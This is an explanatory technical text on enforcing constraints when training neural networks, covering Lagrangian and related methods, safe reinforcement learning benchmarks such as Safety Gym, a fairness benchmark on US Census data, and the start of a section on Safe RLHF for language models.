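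Goertzen and colleagues trained a network to plan ten moves of a vehicle at once, with 500 corrections per plan. Over 100 starting positions, the plans were on average 1.4% worse than the best ones a conventional solver found, compared with 24.8% for a network trained with penalties. The largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058, compared with 0.209 with penalties. So the nonlinear version greatly reduces violations, but a finite number of corrections doesn't remove them. *DiffSlack* (2026) describes another approach, which trains an invertible network to map the feasible set to a ball and then searches along the radius for a feasible output.

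For a few requirements, the network's architecture can make violations impossible without any correction. Wiedemann and colleagues tested one such requirement, that a curve never slope downwards. A network with sign restrictions on its weights had no violations in any of 100 runs, while the augmented Lagrangian avoided violations in 73 runs. The restricted network also fitted the data better than either Lagrangian method and trained slightly faster. Where such an architecture exists, there is little reason to use multipliers, but these architectures are known only for simple requirements such as monotonicity and convexity.

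### Limits on averages

An output layer processes one input at a time, so it cannot enforce a requirement on an average. For example, no single loan decision can violate a requirement that approval rates be equal. A layer could adjust a whole batch of decisions together, but then the decision on each applicant would depend on who else was in the batch.

A designer can replace a limit on an average with the same limit on every case, but this may reduce performance a lot. Suppose a robot averages 10 unsafe events on easy routes and 40 on hard ones, and half of its routes are hard. It meets an average limit of 25. Requiring at most 25 on every route would force it to slow down on the hard routes, because its low count on the easy ones could no longer offset them.

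*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter, because a limit on an average does not guarantee safety in any particular case. A physical robot may need multipliers to keep the average within its limit and a filter to block individual dangerous commands.

### Column generation

Column generation enforces constraints on chosen inputs by taking a weighted average of the outputs of several models. In *CG4AI* (Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues, 2026), the final predictor is $\sum_i p_is_i(x)$, where the $s_i$ are trained models and the weights $p_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. If the constraints on the combined output are linear, a linear program finds the best weights. The randomised models described earlier also get their weights from a linear program, but here every prediction uses the average output instead of one model drawn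 at random.

Suppose a link in a computer network can carry 10 units of traffic. For a given pattern of traffic, model A sends 14 units through it and has a loss of 1, while model B sends 8 and has a loss of 4. The linear program gives A a weight of one-third, so the combined model sends 10 units. Its loss is at most 3 if the loss function is convex. A randomised model with the same weights would overload the link a third of the time.

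The linear program also returns a multiplier for each constraint, here 0.5 per unit of capacity. Loss plus 0.5 times the number of units sent is 8 for both A and B, and the algorithm looks for a model with a lower total. A model with a loss of 2 that sends 11 units has a total of 7.5, so the algorithm adds it. A mixture of two parts of this model to one part B still sends 10 units and lowers the loss bound to 2.67. This search is the model player's move in the Lagrangian game, but here the linear program solves the game exactly for the existing models before each search.

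With neural networks, the search is an ordinary training run, which may miss a model that would help. The linear program includes slack variables so that it always has a solution, and the constraints hold only if they all reach zero. Even then, the guarantee covers only the inputs in the program. Magnouche and colleagues extend the guarantee by searching for the input that most violates the constraints and adding it to the program, but this search is hard when the model is a neural network.

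They tested the framework on handwritten digits and 41 routing problems, and report that it reliably produced feasible predictors with better accuracy than single models. They also consider it an advantage over HardNet that the framework has no correction step. However, each prediction requires running every model with a positive weight, whereas HardNet's linear layer adds a short formula to one network.

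### Constrained policy optimisation

For requirements on averages, a training algorithm can solve a simplified version of the constrained problem at every step. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this for reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Let $g$ be the gradient of the expected reward, $b$ the gradient of the expected cost, and $c$ the current cost minus its limit. The ideal change $\Delta$ in the parameters solves

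$$\max_\Delta\;g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top\Delta\le0,\qquad\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta.$$

The second constraint defines a trust region, where the linear approximations should be reasonably accurate. The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities. When both constraints hold with equality, the solution has the form

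$$\Delta=\alpha H^{-1}(g-\lambda b),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the length of the step and $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the cost. Gradient descent-ascent carries its multiplier over from step to step, but here the algorithm calculates a new one each time, so no accumulated sum can overshoot.

With two parameters, let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta=0.5$, so the step has length at most 1. Let $g=(1,1)$, $b=(1,0)$ and $c=-0.6$. The best step for reward alone is $(0.71,0.71)$, which exceeds the cost limit. Constrained policy optimisation instead takes $(0.6,0.8)$, with a multiplier of 0.25 on the cost constraint.

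If the policy is far over the limit, say with $c=1.5$, no step in the trust region can satisfy the approximate constraint. The algorithm then takes $(-1,0)$, the step that lowers the cost fastest, regardless of reward. In either case, it shortens the step if necessary until estimates from the collected data satisfy the constraints.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) first takes the best step for reward, then projects it onto the linearised constraint. When $c=-0.6$, this gives $(0.6,0.71)$, with slightly less reward than the joint solution. When $c=1.5$, it gives $(-1.5,0.71)$, which satisfies the linearised constraint in one update without a separate recovery rule. But this step has a length of 1.66, well outside the trust region, so the approximation may be poor.

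Both projections and joint steps are possible here because a linear constraint is easy to project onto. The products with $H^{-1}$ take the most computation, and both methods approximate them with an iterative solver instead of inverting $H$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes constrained policy optimisation as more complex to implement than Lagrangian training.

For an exact solution of the trust-region problem before linearisation, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

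$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the limit and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's choice of action instead of the old policy's. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by 140, which is useless for a limit of 25. Yang and colleagues prove the same bound for their method when the current policy is feasible, and a looser one when it is not. In the example with $c=1.5$, the permitted excess is 1.8 times as large.

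These bounds explain why small steps help, but they don't certify a safe policy. Achiam and colleagues therefore suggest tightening the constraint as a safety margin. (The methods' results on safety tasks belong to the next section.)

### Switching between the objective and the constraint

The switching subgradient method uses neither multipliers nor a subproblem. At each step it estimates the largest constraint value, $g(\theta)$, and compares it with a small tolerance $\epsilon_t$:

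$$\theta\leftarrow\begin{cases}\theta-\eta_f\nabla g_0(\theta)&\text{if }g(\theta)\le\epsilon_t,\\ \theta-\eta_c\nabla g(\theta)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A subgradient replaces the gradient at points where the function has a kink. In the $x^2$ problem, with both step sizes at 0.1 and zero tolerance, $x$ moves from 1 to 0.8 on an objective step, then back through 0.9 to 1 on two constraint steps. This cycle repeats, and smaller step sizes narrow its range. The ratio of constraint steps to objective steps equals the correct multiplier, 2, even though the method never computes the multiplier.

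Each step needs only one gradient and an estimate of the constraints. For convex problems, *Advances in Low-Memory Subgradient Optimization* (2019) gives a bound of

$$\frac{2\max\{M_f^2,M_g^2\}\,\Theta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, rounded up, where $M_f$ and $M_g$ limit the slopes of the objective and the constraint, and $\Theta$ limits the distance to a solution. With all three equal to 1 and a target error of 0.01, this is 20,000 steps.

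*Oracle Complexity of Single-Loop Switching Subgradient Methods* (Huang and Lin, 2023) gave the first such analysis for non-convex problems. It guarantees a nearly stationary point instead of a near-optimal one. The functions must be weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of $\|\theta\|^2$ makes them convex. Networks with rectified linear units can violate this condition because they can have downward kinks, which remain however large the multiple is. If the constraint itself is non-convex, Huang and Lin also assume a uniform version of strict feasibility, which excludes traps like the one at $x=1$.

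### Stochastic Ghost

Stochastic Ghost solves a small convex problem at every step, as constrained policy optimisation does, but relaxes the linearised constraints so that a solution always exists. Its direction $d$ solves

$$\min_d\;\nabla g_0(\theta)^\top d+\frac\tau2\|d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(\theta)+\nabla g_i(\theta)^\top d\le\kappa\;\text{ for each }i,$$

with a limit on the size of each entry of $d$. The algorithm then adds a fraction of $d$ to the parameters and reduces that fraction over time. At the trap at $x=1$, where neither function has any slope, $\kappa$ must be at least 1 and the solution is $d=0$, so the model stays put. Constrained policy optimisation and switching would get stuck there too, because all of these methods depend on local slopes.

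Computing $d$ from random batches also introduces bias. Because $d$ is a nonlinear function of the data, its average over small batches is not the direction for the full dataset. Stochastic Ghost corrects this by solving for $d$ four times per step. It draws a random number $N$, then solves on one example, on a batch of $2^{N+1}$ examples, and on each half of that batch. The difference between the large batch's direction and the average of the two halves' directions estimates the bias. The algorithm divides this difference by the probability of drawing $N$ and adds the result to the direction from the single example.

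Each step therefore needs a large and unpredictable amount of computation. If $N$ equals $n$ with probability $0.4\times0.6^n$, 13% of steps need at least 32 examples and 0.6% need at least 2,048. Calculating $\kappa$ takes extra computation, which *Diminishing Stepsize Methods for Nonconvex Composite Problems via Ghost Penalties* (2020) calls "somewhat expensive". However, there is no penalty weight to update. *Stochastic Approximation for Expectation Objective and Expectation Inequality-Constrained Nonconvex Optimization* (2023) proves that the length of $d$ shrinks to zero, given valid estimates of the direction and a technical condition on the objective's values at stationary points, but as the trap shows, a zero direction does not ensure feasibility.

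### A benchmark on US Census data

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma. A network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people to 0.005. Race was not among the network's inputs, and each method was run ten times.

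The comparison includes two augmented Lagrangian methods. The smoothed version adds a term that keeps the parameters close to a slowly moving average of their past values. The table gives means on test data, with standard deviations across runs. Separation measures how much the rate of positive predictions differs between groups among people with the same correct label. Lower values are better in both columns.

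| Method | Separation | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.155 ± 0.015 | 0.209 ± 0.019 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.141 ± 0.028 | 0.211 ± 0.019 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.114 ± 0.014 | 0.244 ± 0.007 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.108 ± 0.018 | 0.223 ± 0.013 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.123 ± 0.059 | 0.239 ± 0.020 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.168 ± 0.036 | 0.212 ± 0.020 |

Compared with plain training, the smoothed augmented Lagrangian reduced separation by 30% and raised the error rate by 1.4 percentage points. Stochastic Ghost varied much more between runs and had the most settings to tune. Switching had worse separation than plain training. Kliachkin and colleagues explain this inconsistently, writing in one place that switching satisfied the constraint best of all the methods and in another that it favoured the objective over the constraint.

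Their tuning results support the first explanation. With the chosen step sizes, switching had an average violation of only 0.003 on validation data, but its loss was 0.567, compared with about 0.45 for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian. Reducing the constraint step from 0.04 to 0.025 lowered the loss to 0.469 but raised the violation to 0.018. A model can satisfy this constraint and still do badly on separation, because equal average losses do not imply equal rates of positive predictions.

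The comparison with the penalty is also less direct than it appears in the table. The penalty acted on differences in accuracy, not loss, and Kliachkin and colleagues chose its weight mainly to satisfy the constraint. On validation data, a weight of 1 reduced the violation from 0.020 to 0.010 without raising the loss above 0.406. The chosen weight of 3 reduced the violation to 0.004 but raised the loss to 0.539. A different weight might have changed the ranking.

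A second test used data from Virginia and five groups defined by marital status. Each group's loss had to be within 0.05 of the average across groups. Plain training exceeded this limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian, switching and Stochastic Ghost all reduced the loss while staying within it. Once tuned, a penalty on each group's deviation did about as well, although on test data it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people. Kliachkin and colleagues found the results more sensitive to the penalty weight than to the constrained methods' settings, particularly those of the smoothed augmented Lagrangian.

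They also report that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for this setting, where the objective and the constraints are non-convex, non-smooth and estimated from random samples. The theory for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian covers only linear constraints, the theory for Stochastic Ghost requires smooth functions, and the theory for the switching method requires weakly convex ones. *Single-Loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* proves a faster rate for a method with a constant penalty on violations, but it also assumes weak convexity.

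## Safety limits in reinforcement learning

The Lagrangian game in reinforcement learning has no duality gap if the model player can choose any policy, which is a better starting point than most problems with neural networks offer. Training can still end with a policy that violates its safety limit. In tests on simulated robots, the result depended heavily on the task, the limit and the rule for updating the multiplier.

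### Rewards, costs and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step. In state $s$ it takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and a cost $c(s,a)$, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad J_R(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

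where $J_C$ is the same sum for costs, $d$ is the constraint level and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Benchmarks often use the plain total over an episode of fixed length instead.

The model player now maximises $J_R-\lambda(J_C-d)$, and the multiplier player minimises it. With $\lambda$ fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. A step with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1 is worth 2.5 when $\lambda=0.5$ and −1 when $\lambda=4$.

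Policy-gradient methods run the current policy and estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. They then make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, removes any further gain from changing an action's probability beyond a set limit in one update, typically about 20%. PPO-Lagrangian estimates a second advantage for the cost and trains on $A_R-\lambda A_C$. After each batch of episodes, it updates the multiplier $\lambda$ with the usual gradient ascent step.

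### Why the gap is zero

The expected reward is not concave in the policy. Averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their rewards, because a policy also determines which states the agent reaches. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, avoid this difficulty by describing each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

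$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The total reward is then $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\rho(s,a)$, which is linear in $\rho$, and so is the total cost. (With continuous states, integrals replace the sums.)

The set of possible visit frequencies is also convex. Suppose one policy spends 9% of its time in a corridor and always turns left there, while another spends 1% of its time there and always turns right. Their average frequencies are 4.5% for turning left and 0.5% for turning right, so a policy with those frequencies turns left with probability 0.9. Choosing actions in proportion to their average frequencies in every state gives a single policy whose reward and cost are exactly the averages of the original two.

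The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the constraint level. If one limit allows a reward of 10 and another allows 20, the limit halfway between them allows at least 15. When rewards are bounded and a strictly feasible policy exists, this concavity implies strong duality. Closing the duality gap for a classifier required choosing randomly between models or dividing the inputs, but here a single policy that randomises its actions is enough.

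A neural network can represent only some policies. Suppose that for every policy, some network's action probabilities differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in total in each state. Paternain and colleagues prove that the value of the game over networks then falls short of the best feasible reward by at most

$$(B_0+\|\lambda\|B)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the rewards and costs of a single step, and $\|\lambda\|$ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. With $B_0$, $B$ and $\|\lambda\|$ equal to 1, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the shortfall is at most 2, when the largest possible total reward is 100. However, Paternain and colleagues point out that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every policy. The result for their algorithm also assumes that reinforcement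 learning gets within a fixed error of the best reply to each set of multipliers.

### When the right multiplier gives the wrong policy

When the duality gap is zero, the best multipliers give the right value but do not necessarily identify the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that patrols two rooms joined by a hub. From the hub it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can either stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hub. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in the hub and a third in each room.

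The Lagrangian gives a reward of 1 for each step in the hub, $\lambda_1$ for each step in room 1 and $\lambda_2$ for each step in room 2. If both multipliers are below 1, the best reply is to spend half the time in the hub, which leaves too little time for the two rooms. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the best reply is to stay forever in the room with that multiplier. The optimal multipliers are $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, where every step earns the same reward. Every policy is then a best reply, including the coin-tossing policy and all the infeasible ones.

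Such ties are common because a constrained reinforcement learning problem can often be solved only by a policy that randomises, whereas an ordinary one always has a best policy that doesn't. When every solution randomises, at least two policies must tie at the best multipliers, as models A and B did earlier.

Gradient descent-ascent then keeps switching between policies. In one run on the patrol problem, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the agent did not change its behaviour until about round 390,000 because it had to relearn how to stay in the room. The time in each room was right on average over the run, but stopping at any round would have given an infeasible policy.

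Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multipliers an input to the policy. During training, they sample many values of $\lambda$, and the policy learns a best reply to each. The multiplier update runs only after training, while the agent is at work:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\;\lambda_i-\frac{\eta_\lambda}{T_0}\sum_{t}\big(r_i(s_t,a_t)-c_i\big)\Big\}.$$

The sum covers the last $T_0$ steps, $r_i$ is 1 for each step in room $i$, and $c_i$ is the required share of time, one-third. With $\eta_\lambda=0.5$, ten steps elsewhere raise a room's multiplier by 1/6, and ten steps inside lower it by 1/3. The multiplier therefore stays balanced only if the agent spends one step in the room for every two elsewhere, which is the required third. The policy switches as soon as the multiplier crosses 1, because it has already learned what to do on either side of 1.

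Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the problem is strictly feasible, rewards are bounded and measurements are unbiased, the agent's long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability one. The expected reward is within $\eta_\lambda B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds $|r_i-c_i|$. In a larger test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met their requirements.

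This approach requires the agent to measure its costs for as long as it operates. It also lets the agent take more risks after a safe period. A delivery robot, for example, would have a low multiplier after a quiet morning and could be less cautious in the afternoon. This effect is limited because the multiplier cannot fall below zero.

### Safety Gym

In November 2019, OpenAI released the benchmark that set the pattern for later tests. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe 18 constrained environments, one for each combination of three simulated robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards. The robots must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding things such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the limit in the experiments was an average of 25 steps with an unsafe interaction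 per episode.

The table gives averages over all 18 environments and three runs per environment, as fractions of the figures for unconstrained PPO. Violation is the final policy's cost above the limit, and cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is an older method that limits the size of each policy update.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
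|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost, but also most of the return. Constrained policy optimisation, which calculates a new multiplier at every step, left more than half of the excess cost. This contradicted the 2017 results of Achiam and colleagues. Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, attribute the failure to approximation errors in environments harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original method had used, and tuned every method by hand.

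On the four-legged robot, unconstrained PPO learned to walk and do the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the safety limit but had a normalised return of zero, and a robot can easily satisfy a safety limit if it achieves nothing.

The ranking can reverse when the limit is very tight. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared constrained policy optimisation with PPO-Lagrangian in six small environments with a limit of 0.5. Constrained policy optimisation found a good policy roughly within the limit in two of them. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in any of the six within a million steps, probably because its multiplier adapted too slowly.

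### Twenty-five fixed multipliers

The Safety Gym experiments used one limit for every task and did not examine the multiplier itself. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues varied the limit and examined the multiplier in a much larger study. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer version of the benchmark. In four tasks a simple robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a legged robot runs as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit.

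For each of eight tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost. They then compared three methods at two limits per task: the fixed multiplier that best suited the limit, gradient ascent, and a PID update. With ten random seeds per configuration, this came to $8\times(25+3\times2)\times10=2{,}480$ runs of 35 million steps each.

The plots show that the same cost limit can reduce return sharply in one task and only slightly in another. In the Circle task, return fell steeply as the cost dropped below about 20, while allowing a higher cost added little return. In Button, return rose almost linearly with cost. For the one-legged Hopper, the trade-off was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again above that. The best multiplier also varied widely between tasks, even though Spoor and colleagues had rescaled the gradients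 so that a multiplier of 1 always gave reward and cost equal weight.

The next table gives results for the tighter limit in each task, averaged over the last 5% of training. Each cell shows the cost and then the return.

| Task and limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient ascent | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 3.9 / 43.4 | 9.6 / 42.4 | 4.1 / 41.3 |
| Goal, 10 | 8.5 / 5.8 | 9.1 / 6.6 | 27.5 / 22.3 |
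| Button, 10 | 11.4 / 0.3 | 7.8 / 0.5 | 15.6 / 3.8 |
| Push, 10 | 11.9 / 0.9 | 8.9 / 0.6 | 10.7 / 2.0 |
| Hopper, 25 | 6.3 / 1,292 | 24.5 / 1,683 | 26.6 / 1,444 |
| Walker, 25 | 3.0 / 2,669 | 22.6 / 3,128 | 29.8 / 3,132 |
| Half-cheetah, 25 | 4.8 / 2,862 | 22.3 / 2,746 | 16.8 / 2,965 |
| Ant, 25 | 0.5 / −2,602 | 27.8 / 3,387 | 18.6 / 3,332 |

In the Goal task, gradient ascent kept the cost to 9.06 and earned a return of 6.62. The PID update earned a higher return, 22.34, by breaking the constraint, with a cost of 27.47, nearly three times the limit. When the limit was 25, gradient ascent earned 22.83 in the same task at a cost of 25.52.

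No method was best in all 16 combinations of task and limit. Among the methods that met the limit, gradient ascent had the highest return in seven cases, the PID update in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining case, the Goal task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. The PID update did best in the other three navigation tasks at that limit. In the speed tasks with a limit of 400, the PID update did best on Hopper, gradient ascent on Walker and Ant, and the fixed multiplier on Half-cheetah.

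Gradient ascent kept to the limit more reliably than the PID update. Its average cost exceeded the limit in four of the 16 cases, by at most 11%, while the PID update's exceeded it in seven. Stooke and colleagues had found that PID control stabilised training, but Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with no derivative term. Its integral gain was 0.0001, while the step size for gradient ascent was 0.035. According to the formulas in the paper, the same violation therefore added 350 times as much to the accumulated part of the multiplier under gradient ascent. The difference in results may be due more to how fast the multiplier changed than to the kind of update used.

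Costs can differ widely between seeds even when the average is under the limit. On Half-cheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs must have been far over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than they need. They also recommend testing each task at several limits, such as 15 and 40 for Goal, because the best method may change with the limit.

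### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state, which can make a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the expected future cost from every starting state to stay within a limit. Each state then needs its own multiplier, so a neural network computes them, as in the fairness method of Narasimhan and colleagues.

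Earlier multiplier networks oscillated badly. Raising the price at a hazard also raises it at safe states nearby, because a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. And when the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the hazard disappears from the recent data, so the network can forget that it was dangerous. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian and change how the network learns. For each state they calculate a target,

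$$\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+c\,F(s)\},$$

where $F(s)$ is the expected future cost and $c$ is the penalty coefficient, and train the network to match it. With a multiplier of 0.5, a cost of 0.3 and $c=2$, the target is 1.1.

In eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, the method balanced return and cost better overall than seven other algorithms. A scalar multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly, while a PID update oscillated less but often had a lower return. Replacing the targets with plain gradient steps brought back some of the oscillation. The learned multipliers increased around an obstacle as the robot's speed rose, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

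The convergence proof assumes that the reward is concave and the cost convex in the policy, which is generally not true in reinforcement learning. The visit-frequency argument would normally solve this problem, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that it is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints. In their experiments, a limit of zero made the policies too cautious, so they allowed an expected future cost of up to 0.1 from each state, which a 10% chance of one immediate violation would satisfy.

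### New controllers and policies

Other recent work keeps a single multiplier and tries to control it better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a technique from engineering that estimates the combined effect of noise and policy changes on the cost, and corrects the multiplier for it. PID updates are a special case. The method also lowers the limit gradually. If the cost starts level at 100 and the final limit is 25, the temporary limit after time $t$ is

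$$25+75(1+kt)e^{-kt},$$

where $k$ sets the speed. It is about 80 when $kt=1$ and 28 when $kt=5$.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in the number of violations, up to 89% in their size and up to 67% in average cost. They also derive a safe minimum for one of the controller's settings, but to calculate it an engineer would have to estimate how sharply the training process reacts to changes in cost.

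Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model as the policy in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* Most policies for continuous control choose actions from a bell curve around one preferred action, which cannot represent two separate good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A diffusion policy can represent both because it starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. Training was unstable when the plain Lagrangian guided those steps. The augmented Lagrangian smoothed the guidance, and the resulting method achieved competitive returns with fewer constraint violations than earlier methods.

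Cheng and colleagues also state that the augmentation leaves the best policy unchanged. With a positive multiplier, however, the two Lagrangians are equal only for actions whose expected cost is exactly at the limit. A policy that assigns probability to actions with different costs would therefore change somewhat.

### What an average-cost limit permits

The limit applies to the finished policy, but the agent also acts unsafely while it learns. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a Lagrangian agent may break its constraints during training if the multiplier is too small, and may learn too slowly if it starts too large. Safety Gym's limit allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe, so a run of ten million steps that met the limit throughout could still include 250,000 unsafe ones. This is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a real robot.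 OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) set the goal of agents that are safe even while they learn. Ray and colleagues accept that standard methods without a memory of past experience cannot get very close to this goal, because they must keep having unsafe events to learn from them.

A Lagrangian method also gives a policy no incentive to stay below the limit. In two Safety Gym environments, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that PPO-Lagrangian always settled at the permitted number of violations. If the limit is 25 and a robot could reduce its violations to 5 by giving up a little reward, training will still produce a policy with 25. By default, brushing against a vase also counts the same as hitting a moving obstacle at speed, so the number of violations doesn't measure their severity.

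A limit on the average cost can also allow rare severe episodes. Suppose that 99 episodes out of 100 have no cost and one has a cost of 1,000. The average is 10, well within the limit of 25. Ray and colleagues describe two constraints that would catch this. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some threshold, such as 100. The other constraint limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. Here the worst 5% have an average cost of 200, so the policy would violate a limit of 25 on that figure.

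The multiplier game can handle a chance constraint if the state records the cost so far. An episode whose total cost exceeds 100 then incurs an ordinary cost of 1 at the last step, and the argument for a zero duality gap still applies. The agent can also become more careful as it uses up its allowance. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues that makes the reward minus infinity once the allowance runs out, to try to keep almost every episode within the limit. The 2026 paper instead uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove limits on total regret and violation but gives up that stricter aim.

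Methods that guarantee safety in every state depend on identifying the states from which the agent can still avoid harm. Cheng and colleagues point out that these states are usually unknown, and that underestimating how many there are makes the agent overcautious and lowers its reward.

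## Safety constraints in training language models

A language model can meet a limit on harmful answers by refusing every request, but developers also want helpful answers. They usually train for this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate network learns from their choices to score responses, and reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score.

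The constrained version uses two learned scores, a reward $r(x,y)$ for how helpful response $y$ is to prompt $x$ and a cost $c(x,y)$ for how harmful it is. The language model is the policy $\pi$, and training solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E[c(x,y)]\le\tau.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the language model before this training, and $\tau$ is the constraint level. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's responses, and it grows as the model moves away from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

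### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning. In ordinary RLHF, annotators give a single overall preference, so each must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues had annotators rank responses on each quality separately and label each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

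A score learned only from comparisons has no natural zero, so a limit on it would be arbitrary. The cost model therefore also learns from the safety labels. For a response with cost $c$, it estimates the probability that the response is unsafe as $\sigma(c)=1/(1+e^{-c})$, so a cost of 0 means 50% and a cost of 3 means about 95%. Dai and colleagues originally aimed for a cost of at most zero for every response, but reinforcement learning cannot easily ensure this, so they limited the average cost instead.

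They updated the logarithm of the multiplier, using a moving average of the cost:

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda\,(\text{average cost}-\tau).$$

This keeps the multiplier positive but makes it change slowly when it is small. With $\alpha=0.04$ and an average cost 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises by 0.083 in one step, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.0008. If the multiplier has fallen during a long safe period, it will rise slowly after a new violation.

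The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then fine-tuned the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

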